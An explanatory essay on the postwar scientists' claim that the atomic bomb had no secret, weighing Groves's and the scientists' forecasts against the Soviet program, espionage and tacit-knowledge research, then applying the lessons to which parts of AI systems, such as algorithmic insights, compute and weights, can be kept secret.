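# The scientists' claim that the atomic bomb had no secret, and its use in debates over AI secrecy

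## What did the atomic scientists mean when they said there was no secret?

In 1945 and 1946, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many American scientists argued that the atomic bomb had no secret. Many of them had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the weapon. They meant that no single formula or design stood between other countries and the bomb, although much of the public imagined one. They said any industrial nation could work out the physics for itself, build the plants and have bombs within a few years, however carefully the United States guarded its papers. Major General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had run the project, thought a country working alone would need 15 to 20 years. People who argue about secrecy in artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the episode.

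### What a bomb takes, and what August 1945 gave away

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each split nucleus releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. With enough of the right material together (the critical mass), the reaction multiplies until the bomb blows itself apart. Physicists were discussing chain reactions openly in 1939, when a newspaper ran a headline that a bit of uranium "could wreck New York". Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that Leo Szilard, a physicist who worried about German readers, tried and failed that April to delay a Paris group's paper on the neutrons that fission releases.

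Getting the material is much harder. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosion. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so engineers have to separate the two by a tiny difference in weight. The alternative is to run a reactor that turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb, and then extract the plutonium chemically. Every bomb needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium.

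Groves gave the project's costs to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). The two main separation plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had cost about $895 million to develop and build. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, had cost about $350 million. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had cost about $60 million. The whole project cost a little over $2 billion, so bomb design was roughly three percent of the total. Groves told the senators that if he had to repeat the job in some other country, his real worry would be the separation plants, not Los Alamos.

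After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which nobody outside the project could have been sure of before. In *The Absolute Weapon*, a Yale study, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) recalled an old military axiom that the only way to keep a device secret is to keep its existence secret. On that view, the essential secrecy ended on August 6, 1945.

That same August, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired the physics department at Princeton. Smyth described five ways of making fissile material. Four separated uranium-235, using gas diffusion, electromagnets, heat, or centrifuges (which the project dropped after a pilot plant). The fifth made plutonium. He also wrote that physicists had expected the critical mass to be between 2 and 100 kilograms, and indicated that the true figure was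 nearer the low end.

He left out the working design of the bomb and the engineering detail of the plants. Groves, who had approved publication, said the book held only science that people already knew or could easily deduce. Brodie and colleagues reported that, according to scientists close to the project, the book contained substantially everything the project's own scientists had known at the end of 1942, and that those scientists had needed only two and a half more years to get a bomb. These descriptions could both be true, because Groves considered the industrial work after 1942 the real achievement, and the book included very little of it.

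### The argument for "no secret"

The scientists took their case to the public in *One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946), a one-dollar paperback of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others. It sold a hundred thousand copies. Ivan Oelrich, introducing a reissue in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), reduced the scientists' longer argument to two claims, that the bomb had no secret and that there was no defense against it.

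The scientists' claim starts from the fact that anyone can study nature. If an American physicist measures a property of uranium, a Russian physicist can measure it too. Classifying the American measurement forces the Russian to repeat the work but doesn't prevent it from succeeding.

The Manhattan Project also proved that a bomb could be built. It had to pursue several processes at once because nobody knew which would succeed, or whether any would. Another country would now know that several had worked. The political scientist Bernard Brodie, who wrote the chapters on the weapon, thought such a country could pick one process, probably plutonium, ignore the others, and roughly match American output at less than half the cost.

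The third step concerns talent and money, and it is the one most open to attack. Brodie argued that other countries would not need as many engineers as America had, because they could put all of them on this one job. Before the war the Japanese navy had concentrated on getting a good torpedo and ended up with a superb one, while lagging in almost every other kind of naval weapon. He also described a naval officer, formerly at Los Alamos, who tried to impress an audience with the project's difficulties by recalling a problem that was solved only because one scientist had misunderstood another. Brodie remarked that the United States could hardly rest its security on foreign scientists being unable to misunderstand each other.

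The scientists used these steps to estimate how soon other countries could build bombs. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe addressed the question in the book's chapter "How close is the danger?" (also in the London edition, Masters 1947). According to the review in Time's *Science* section, they believed that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years without stealing anything. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, told the Senate committee to expect the first Russian bombs in about three years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Atomic Race*. Brodie estimated that powers other than Britain and Canada would need five to ten years to start producing bombs in quantity.

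The estimate mattered because the scientists also warned that there was no effective defense against the bomb. Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, explained in *One World or None* why a good share of the bombs would get through even elaborate defenses. If he was right, a country's lead would not protect it once a rival had enough bombs to destroy its cities. So the scientists concluded that only international control could help, and that it had to be established within those few years. Many of them wanted a world government strong enough to prevent war, and Szilard thought international inspectors could stop countries from making bombs.

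The scientists also warned about what would happen if countries tried to keep the secret anyway. In his chapter of the book, the chemist Harold Urey foresaw an America in which atomic generals conferred in secret and police hunted everywhere for spies, with other countries going the same way. The scientists had a stake in the matter, because they wanted their science open again after years of military rules, and arguing that secrets were worth little served that end. This doesn't make their estimates wrong, but it is a reason to look hard at the third step, where physicists had the least expertise.

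### Truman, Groves and the case for a long lead

President Harry Truman partly accepted the scientists' claim that there was no secret. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* reported that in August 1945 he had promised that the three countries holding the secret would keep it until someone found a way to control the bomb. On October 3, in his *Special Message to the Congress on Atomic Energy*, Truman (1945) told legislators that scientists agreed almost unanimously that other countries already had the essential theory and that foreign research could catch up with the rest in time. In its *International* section, Time wrote that this paragraph of the message "changed everything" because it moved the discussion away from the unreal question of whether to share the secret or keep it.

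But Truman had specified "theoretical" knowledge, and Brodie noticed the word. Five days later Truman made the distinction explicit. According to a transcript from the Truman Library (1945), he told reporters that the science was already known worldwide and that the only exception was "the know-how of putting that knowledge practically to work".

People on this side of the debate thought American know-how would delay other countries only briefly. A common summary wrongly attributes this division to the scientists, as if they had said that physics would leak but know-how could be kept. Seitz and Bethe's five years was an estimate for producing bombs, including building the plants. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was even blunter in *The Atomic Issue*, an essay from the same debate that the magazine Providence reprinted in 2020. He granted that the exact structure of the bomb was a secret,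 but he thought good scientists and technicians anywhere could repeat both the processing of uranium and the manufacture of the bomb in 18 months to three years.

Groves thought secrecy would keep other countries from catching up for a long time. His testimony of November 28 and 29, 1945 is the best statement of that view, and it is much more careful than its reputation suggests. Like the scientists, he did not believe in a magic formula. He said that a family can keep the recipe for bitters as a trade secret, and that someone could probably pass it on in half an hour. But nobody, he said, could pass on what it took to run the atomic plants "in half an hour or in half a century", because you had to build up the people who could do it. Later writers call this tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down.

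He supported this with examples. At Hanford, the Du Pont company used more than 10,000 subcontractors. At least half of what they supplied required special know-how, some of which had taken American industry more than 18 months to learn. The individual parts of the electromagnetic plant worked long before the plant did, and good managers spent many months getting them to work together. Even after the pilot plant was built, most of the details of the Hanford plant still had to be worked out.

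So Groves gave different estimates for different tasks. He said a country that made a serious effort could catch up on the basic science in about two years. Producing a bomb in complete secrecy, with no outside help, would take 15 to 20 years, more likely 20. It would take five to seven with open help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which he named for its precision machinery. Time later reported that Langmuir scoffed at a Groves forecast of "20 to 60 years". The transcript of those two days records the estimate as 15 to 20, along with his remark that this might be too low and the true figure might be 40 or 50.

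Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the committee, asked Groves whether this was a guess. "Yes, sir, it is a guess," Groves said. He added, fairly, that nobody had a better basis than he did for judging what the job had taken in America. But the forecast also depended on what other countries could do, and he could infer little about that from his experience at Oak Ridge and Hanford. He admitted that some of those countries were closed to outsiders. He believed that no other nation had yet pursued the bomb vigorously. People who had been in some of the closed countries had told him that the system there would never produce managers brave enough to make the necessary mistakes.

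Another of Groves's answers does not fit easily with the long forecast. Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked how quickly he could repeat the project with no plants, using only what he now knew. Groves said it would take about two years if nobody interfered, compared with almost three the first time. If so, everything the project had learned would save the United States about one year, and the rest of the time would go into building. That fits his view that industry was the bottleneck. It also suggests that a rival's delay would depend mostly on its industry and much less on how well Americans guarded their documents. McMahon tried to lower the estimate by supposing, as Brodie had, that a builder would use only the best process. Groves replied that a single process would take longer, three or four years, and declined to explain why in an open hearing.

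Confidence in a long monopoly also rested on uranium ore, which Groves would not discuss in public. Since 1944 he had chaired a joint American and British trust that was buying up foreign supplies, in the hope that a rival without good ore could not build a bomb, whatever its physicists knew. When a senator asked about raw materials, Groves said he would not answer in an open hearing, and warned the reporters behind him to read nothing into that. Brodie doubted that a lack of ore would hold anyone back for long. He counted four places with substantial rich deposits: northern Canada, the Belgian Congo, Colorado and Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia, the last of which would probably supply the Soviet Union. He also found it hardly conceivable that there was no more ore in all of Russia, and ore was such a small part of a bomb's cost that a determined country could afford to mine poor deposits.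 In *The Winning Weapon*, the historian Gregg Herken (1980) judged Washington's larger hope in 1946, that the bomb would be a winning weapon, to be an illusion.

### Denial and delay

Groves and the scientists agreed on a good deal. Both held that physicists had known the basic principles since 1939 and that no defense against the bomb was in sight. Groves also agreed that a lead was not enough, saying it would do no good to be a few steps ahead if others were right behind "and they have enough". Yet the scientists called secrecy futile, while Groves called it vital.

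The most useful answer comes from the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a reply to a reader of *Why spy?* (2015). The scientists thought the purpose of secrecy was to preserve a permanent American monopoly, a goal that can be called denial. Secrecy can't achieve denial, because other scientists can always discover the same facts through their own experiments. Groves and the better-informed generals never expected to keep the bomb from anyone forever. They wanted delay, which meant making a rival spend more years and money on the bomb, and this might also discourage some countries from trying. Secrecy can achieve delay even if every claim the scientists made about physics is true, because a rival that has to reinvent every trick of the trade will be slower than one that can read about them.

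Groves's testimony supports this. He counted on an interval of at least five to seven years in any case, and he hoped that by then governments would have settled enough of their quarrels not to start bombing each other immediately. He had also told Secretary of War Henry Stimson, in a memorandum of April 23, 1945, that continued American leadership would greatly improve the chances of preserving peace. The "no secret" case also doesn't address his argument that if America published everything and the other side published nothing, the other side would eventually learn something America did not know and pull ahead.

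The different aims explain much of the quarrel, but not all of it. Even if everyone had agreed that the aim was delay, five years and twenty years would still have been rival predictions about the same event, with different implications for policy. A government with twenty years can negotiate slowly and guard its plants in the meantime, but if it has only five, most of the time may be gone before a treaty is ready. The scientists also conceded more with their five-year estimate than with their slogan. If a competent country needs five years, something is slowing it down, and a government might reasonably want to avoid reducing that obstacle. The scientists did have good grounds to deny that any amount of guarding would make the delay permanent.

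### The law of 1946 and the secret in the public mind

The Army backed a bill in Congress that would have carried much of the wartime system into peacetime, and at first it looked likely to pass. But the dissatisfied project scientists proved a formidable lobby. According to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), by the end of 1945 support for the bill in Congress had collapsed, Truman had withdrawn his own, and McMahon was offering a civilian-run and much less secretive plan that read as though the scientists had written it.

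The scientists got civilian control of the bomb program. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, transferred the program from the Army to a new Atomic Energy Commission. But the scientists did badly on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken that February, while the bill was still before the Senate, and the final law created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material for power, unless the Commission decided that a particular item was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

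Under the 1946 Act, information that meets this definition is secret from the start and an official has to act to release it, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The information doesn't have to come from the government. On this reading, which lawyers later called "born secret," a physicist without a clearance who works out something about bomb design at home has produced Restricted Data as soon as the idea occurs to them. The rule at least makes sense as a way to cause delay, since it stops private researchers from saving a rival some work. It fits much less well with the scientists' premise, because American law doesn't bind a Russian physicist who has the same idea.

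Outside Congress, people kept believing in a single secret despite what the scientists and Groves had said. Wellerstein says that politicians and the lay public gave "the secret" a somewhat totemic quality in the late 1940s and early 1950s. He cites "The Atomic Secret in Red Hands?", an article by the historian David Kaiser about the suspicion that fell on theoretical physicists in those years. If people think of the secret as an equation, they will suspect a theorist, who can memorize equations, far more than the manager of a diffusion plant. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, Americans who believed in such a secret could readily explain the test by assuming that somebody had handed it over.

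## Was the claim true?

Between 1945 and 1967, several groups tried to design or build a bomb without American help or with only stolen American information. Their results are the best evidence on whether the scientists were right. The evidence is uneven because only one of these groups, the Soviet government, had the means to build what it designed.

### The Pennsylvania manuscript

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to figure out how the bomb worked in the autumn of 1945. All nine had worked on radar during the war, so they had never seen the Manhattan Project's papers and had no legal duty to keep its secrets. Their leader, William Stephens, was an assistant professor, and the youngest was a 22-year-old graduate student. By design, none was an expert on the topic he or she lectured on. They read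 the prewar papers on fission and the Smyth Report, then worked out for themselves what the report left out.

Smyth had mentioned only one way to set off a bomb, firing one piece of fissile material into another as in a gun. The Hiroshima bomb worked like that. In a chapter that grew out of a seminar by Park Miller, the group described a second way, implosion. Explosives around a ball of fissile material go off together and squeeze it from every side. This packs the atoms closer, so a neutron is more likely to hit one before it escapes, and a ball that was too small to explode can now do so. The Nagasaki bomb had to work this way because its plutonium, made in a reactor, contained impurities that gave off stray neutrons. In a gun, those neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle.

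So within months, outsiders had reached one of the ideas the project guarded most closely. Officials treated even the word "implosion" as taboo, and they declassified the idea only in 1951, for use as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. But the group had only a partial sketch. They wrote of squeezing a core of uranium-235, which suggests they hadn't realized that plutonium made the method necessary. They also had no way to check their guess. William Parsons, the naval officer who had been in charge of the bomb on the Hiroshima flight, suspected that they had tried out their ideas on former Los Alamos physicists and learned from the reactions. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein reports no evidence for the suspicion.

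The group's publisher worried about the book, and the authors agreed to let the War Department read it. At Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury and John Manley saw that asking the authors to cut a particular passage would confirm that it was right. They could safely ask them to remove everything on how a bomb is assembled, but nothing narrower. Bradbury urged the War Department to say that the book didn't involve the project's work and to make no other comment.

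Groves insisted that the group remove the section on bomb design. William Hutchinson, who ran the Declassification Office, went to Philadelphia and demanded to know where they had found the word "implosion". Stephens replied that it was in Webster's dictionary. By asking, Hutchinson had confirmed that the word mattered. He explained afterwards that the War Department would rather have potential enemies work the idea out for themselves than read it in American books. The secrecy was meant only to delay them. The group gave way, and their book appeared in late 1948 without the section. Apparently nobody reviewed it. Thirty or forty copies of the earlier version and the seminar notes had already gone out, and the publisher had lost the list of recipients.

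Withholding research can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books.

### What the Soviets had to work with

The book under review was *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the Stanford historian David Holloway. In a 2018 interview for the Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*, he stressed how much Soviet physicists had done before they received any reports from spies. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They built on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, who used it himself to reach a similar result in Britain. This is the kind of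 independent discovery the American scientists had in mind. The German invasion then stopped the Soviet work. The project was later revived but stayed small until Hiroshima, with perhaps a thousand people.

Stalin ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. In January 1946 he told its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, to work on a large scale and spare no expense. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a plutonium implosion bomb about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

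The Princeton historian Michael Gordin, author of *Red Cloud at Dawn*, told the Carnegie Council that espionage was important to the Soviet bomb project, but less so than people tend to think, because the Americans had published so much. Soviet managers could learn from the Smyth Report and other open sources how many plants they needed, the order of the processes, and what a factory worker had to know. They had this material translated and distributed widely. They could also learn from what Smyth had left out.

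The spies supplied about a thousand pages of relevant material, and the most valuable came from two physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee who had become a British subject, and Ted Hall was the youngest physicist there. Each independently told the Soviets that a gun-type design would not work with plutonium and that they would need implosion. Accounts differ on how much else they passed on. Gordin said that they gave the basic idea, with no formula or indication of scale, and left the Soviets to work out the rest. But the sociologist MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes the package that Fuchs handed over in June 1945 as an attempt at a comprehensive description of the bomb, including a detailed diagram. Even with a diagram, the bomb was not easy to copy. Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from the American ones, so engineers had to measure their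 properties afresh even where they had full American details, according to a passage from Gordin's book quoted in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023).

The Soviets worried most about uranium, and in August 1945 they did not know where they would get it. Soviet teams searching Germany found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their own zone of Germany. Soviet ore was poor but usable. It often contained only one or two percent uranium, compared with 50 percent or more in the best ore under American control, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), an article in the agency's own journal.

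The ore shortage affected which bomb the Soviets could build first. A gun bomb needs a large amount of highly enriched uranium. An implosion bomb needs a much smaller amount of plutonium, which a reactor can make from ordinary uranium. For a country short of ore and without working separation plants, plutonium was the more promising route. But a plutonium bomb required implosion, which Smyth had not discussed, so Fuchs and Hall supplied the most important missing information. The ore shortage only partly explains plutonium's advantage, because a reactor also needs a great deal of uranium before it makes any plutonium. The difficulty of separation probably mattered at least as much.

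### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. It tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so by his estimate spying saved two to three years.

Gordin doubts that stolen data saved so much time. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, ran the project and feared that the documents were a trap. He had every item checked and rechecked, and set up parallel laboratories to do it. Gordin calls this vetting an enormous part of the project's work. If scientists must redo an experiment to check a stolen result, the theft may save them very little time. The papers were also in English and often out of date, and only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies were allowed to read them. Gordin thinks that the Soviets, working from public information, would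 probably have reached the bomb "in not much longer". Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, also reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the bomb. Khariton had led the design work, so he had a reputation to protect, but he also knew what his laboratory had done.

Fuchs delivered his description of the bomb in June 1945. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946 and the first production reactor in June 1948, and the Soviet test came 14 months after that. For most of those four years, the Soviets had a description of a bomb but no plutonium to build one. The stolen design could have brought the test forward only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished after the plutonium was ready, or if stolen data also sped up the plants. Both are plausible. Los Alamos had struggled badly with implosion, and knowing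 which approach had worked kept the Soviets from wasting effort on others. But the time spent checking the stolen information would have reduced either saving. Two or three years therefore looks more like an upper estimate of the time saved than a middle one, though there is no way to test this.

### The forecasts and the result

Here are the main forecasts from the debate, with the official American one beside them.

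| Forecaster | When | Expected first bomb | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langmuir | late 1945 | about 1948 | none stated |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | alone and in secret |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1950 to 1952 | with open Western help |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | about 1951 | without stealing anything |
| US intelligence | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | none stated |
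| *Actual Soviet test* | | *August 1949* | *with spies and the Smyth Report* |

Langmuir's forecast came within about a year of the actual date, and Seitz and Bethe's within about two. But Seitz and Bethe had forecast what a country could do without theft, so their forecast should be compared with Holloway's estimate that the Soviets would have had the bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spying. By that measure they were right or at most a year too early. Groves's long forecast was off by at least eight years even against Holloway's dates. His shorter forecast was off by only about a year, though the Soviets got their help by theft and not openly.

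The official estimate is the most instructive failure, because the analysts who wrote it had secret reports. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gives mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb. Steury found that analysts began in October 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953, and that more analysis only moved them towards the later end. They repeated mid-1953 on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, some of them repeated it again three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced it.

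Analysts underestimated how much uranium ore the Soviet Union had. In early 1947 a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, so the Soviets could have been making as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts set this aside because prewar geological surveys said that the Soviet Union didn't have that much uranium. Two years later they were still underrating Soviet industry. According to the State Department cover note to the July 1949 estimate, analysts had not heard even low-grade rumors of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor, although the Soviets had by then been making plutonium in a graphite reactor for a year.

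Groves reasoned in a similar way. Reviewing Gordin's book in American Scientist (2010), the physicist Frank von Hippel noted that Groves had based his 20-year estimate largely on the ore contracts. But few people had prospected for uranium before 1939, because it had little use beyond coloring pottery, so a survey of known deposits mostly showed where people had looked. Von Hippel criticized Gordin for a similar error, believing that controlling uranium ore can still stop the spread of the bomb. He pointed out that a country could even extract uranium from seawater.

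Gordin argued that all the forecasters were working from two cases. The Americans had built a bomb in about three and a half years, and the Germans had never built one. Any estimate between those two depended on guesses about Soviet talent, uranium and spying, and about when the Soviets had started, which in a sense they did three times, in 1940, 1943 and 1945. The scientists guessed better about talent because they knew Soviet physicists such as Lev Landau and Igor Tamm. Most generals and diplomats lacked that knowledge, but it helped with only one of the things the scientists had to guess.

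### Tacit knowledge and "uninvention"

Groves had also argued that written documents could not convey the skill of running the plants. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made a stronger version of that argument and applied it to designing the bomb itself. They drew on weapons designers' recollections and the history of the bomb's spread.

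Physicists had expected the bomb's design to be the easy part. According to the two authors' article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. This counts against the scientists' side of the 1945 debate, because its members were as far removed from the engineering as those physicists had been.

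Weapons designers continued to rely on skills they could not write down. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, draws on MacKenzie and Spinardi and on other studies of the American laboratories. He reports that a laboratory needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level. They had what they called judgment, a sense of what a small change to a design would do, and computer programs did not replace it. Designers were often pleased if a test came within 25 percent of the prediction.

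In later programs, having the documents did not make up for lacking the experience. The Soviets had Fuchs's papers, and the British had Fuchs himself and other veterans of Los Alamos, but both had to reinvent much of what the Americans had learned. Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviets. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, California, whose designers could read everything Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis judges that this barely sped up Pakistan's program.

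MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from such cases that nuclear weapons could, in an important though qualified sense, be uninvented. If all design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, much of the skill would be lost even though the documents survived. A country that wanted the bomb again would have to partly reinvent it, with some of the delays and failures of a first attempt. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) later used a similar idea in a plan to make disarmament last by dismantling the whole network of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons.

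There is good evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a bomb program, but weaker evidence that the delay would be long. The Livermore team failed partly because it was trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so its record exaggerates how hard it is to copy a known bomb. The British and the Soviets both succeeded within a few years of seriously starting. Tacit knowledge also matters less as industry builds skills into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and that laboratories now buy as a machine. Somebody reinventing the bomb in a later decade would have better electronics and machine tools, and far better computers, than Los Alamos had. Dennis expects a lack of tacit knowledge to make a program slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but not to stop it.

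### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory set up something close to a controlled trial of the "no secret" claim. It asked a few physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Officials at the time were worried about which "Nth country" would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, but government reviewers cut most of the technical content.

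David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both with new doctorates, began working half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The managers were careful to have all technical questions and answers put in writing, so that no expert could accidentally give the designers a hint through a facial expression, the sort of leak that Parsons had suspected in Pennsylvania.

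The designers decided that a uranium gun was the easier job but chose plutonium and implosion, partly because that design had more room for later improvement and partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. The team had a first complete design by December 1965 and a final one a year later. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at three man-years over two and a half years. After the last briefing at Livermore, Frank told the team that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

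This is strong evidence that by the 1960s capable people could design a first-generation bomb without secret documents or a teacher. It also counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, since three novices with no apprenticeship produced a design that experts thought would work. But several conditions made the task easier. The three men were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and could use the laboratory's computers. They could also read two decades of open literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors that had not existed in 1945. And they only had to design the bomb, which nobody tested. They never cast an explosive charge or machined plutonium, and much of the tacit knowledge is in that work.

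The designers also didn't have to obtain the plutonium. Frank's report treats fissile material as a separate problem, and cost estimates show that it was a much larger one than the design, which took three man-years. A country that wanted five to ten bombs a year would need a 200-megawatt reactor with processing plants, at about $60 million. Running them would take several hundred people, a hundred tons of uranium and some $10 million a year.

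### Ideas, know-how and material

Fissile material was the most important barrier to building a bomb. Official Soviet figures for 1951 show that more than 600,000 people worked on some part of the atomic project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. When Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in 1949, they had no second one. Know-how was the next most important barrier, though it is hard to separate from material because so much of it concerned running the plants that produced it. Ideas were the weakest barrier. Outsiders arrived at the bare idea of implosion, Los Alamos's best secret, in a few months, although making it work took far longer.

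Groves was right that the main difficulty was industrial, as every later program confirmed. But he misjudged how many years the monopoly would last, because he trusted the ore contracts and underestimated Soviet managers. The scientists' estimate was nearly right, and they were right that guarding the physics would not preserve the monopoly. They were wrong to the extent that "no secret" meant nothing worth stealing, since even a skeptic like Gordin considers the warning about plutonium crucial.

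Seitz and Bethe's forecast was also right partly by luck. The argument that anyone can study nature explains why the Soviets could build a bomb, but not why they built one in four years, in a country that had just lost some 27 million people and much of its industry. That speed required Stalin to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else, and Seitz and Bethe could not have predicted from physics that he would.

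## Which parts of an AI system can be kept secret, and for how long?

Secrecy protected some parts of the atomic bomb much better than others, and the same is true of an AI system. To make a language model, a company runs enormous amounts of text through thousands of specialized chips, which adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

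| Part | What it is | Closest atomic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something works | Proof that a method or capability is possible | Hiroshima |
| Algorithmic insight | A method or piece of design know-how that makes models better or cheaper to build | The idea of implosion |
| Tacit know-how | Skill at running experiments and large training runs | Skill at running the plants and designing weapons |
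| Compute | The computing power that trains and runs models | Fissile material |
| Model weights | The file of numbers that makes up a trained model | None |

### The knowledge that something works

The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible. When an AI company releases a model with a new ability, it likewise shows its rivals that the ability is possible, and it usually reveals more. Nobody could buy an atomic bomb in 1945 and experiment with it, but a rival can put thousands of questions to a released model and study the answers.

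*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares a laboratory's breakthrough to the first four-minute mile. After one laboratory succeeds, others realize they can too and put effort into it. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. A company could hide its success by keeping the model to itself and saying nothing about it, but then it could not sell the model.

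### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, examines how a company could protect its methods. It defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers ways of training a model, improving it after the main training, and running it more cheaply. It excludes the weights, the raw data and anything already public.

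In their account, four properties determine how easily an insight leaks: its size, how many people have access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. One employee can memorize a trick that fits in a few sentences, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. Each additional person who needs an insight to do their job could pass it on. Stealing source code requires different methods from obtaining knowledge that only a few researchers have in their heads. A rival can infer part of a model's design from its answers and speed, but may see no sign of a subtle training trick.

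An insight's value to a thief also depends on how well it transfers to other models and hardware, and on how long it gives an advantage. That ranges from weeks to years, and ends when a better method replaces the insight or somebody else discovers it independently.

RAND found no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Bulky insights are easier to protect, but some of the most important are very compact. Workshop participants said that the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models now use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Groves had argued that nobody could explain how to run his plants in half an hour, but a researcher could explain many AI insights in less time than that.

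Ten experts attended the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. They judged which attacks would be feasible for different attackers, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. They worried most about people: bribed employees, planted job candidates, and staff who say too much at conferences. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems. These are the judgments of 20 people, not a count of actual thefts, but they fit the history of the bomb, where the most valuable leaks came from two physicists.

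RAND's main remedy, like Groves's, is to divide the work into compartments so that few people know everything. At the strictest of RAND's five security levels, researchers would work in isolated buildings, with restricted travel and no remote work. The experts mostly agreed that stopping a determined state would take such measures and that these would be very costly. They disagreed about whether the insights were worth protecting at that cost.

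### What 18 months of insights are worth

The RAND team cites an estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, that better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This gives a rough value for a secret lead. If a laboratory has 18 months' worth of insights that its rival lacks, the lead equals 2.25 halvings, and the rival would need about 4.8 times as much compute (2^2.25) to get the same result.

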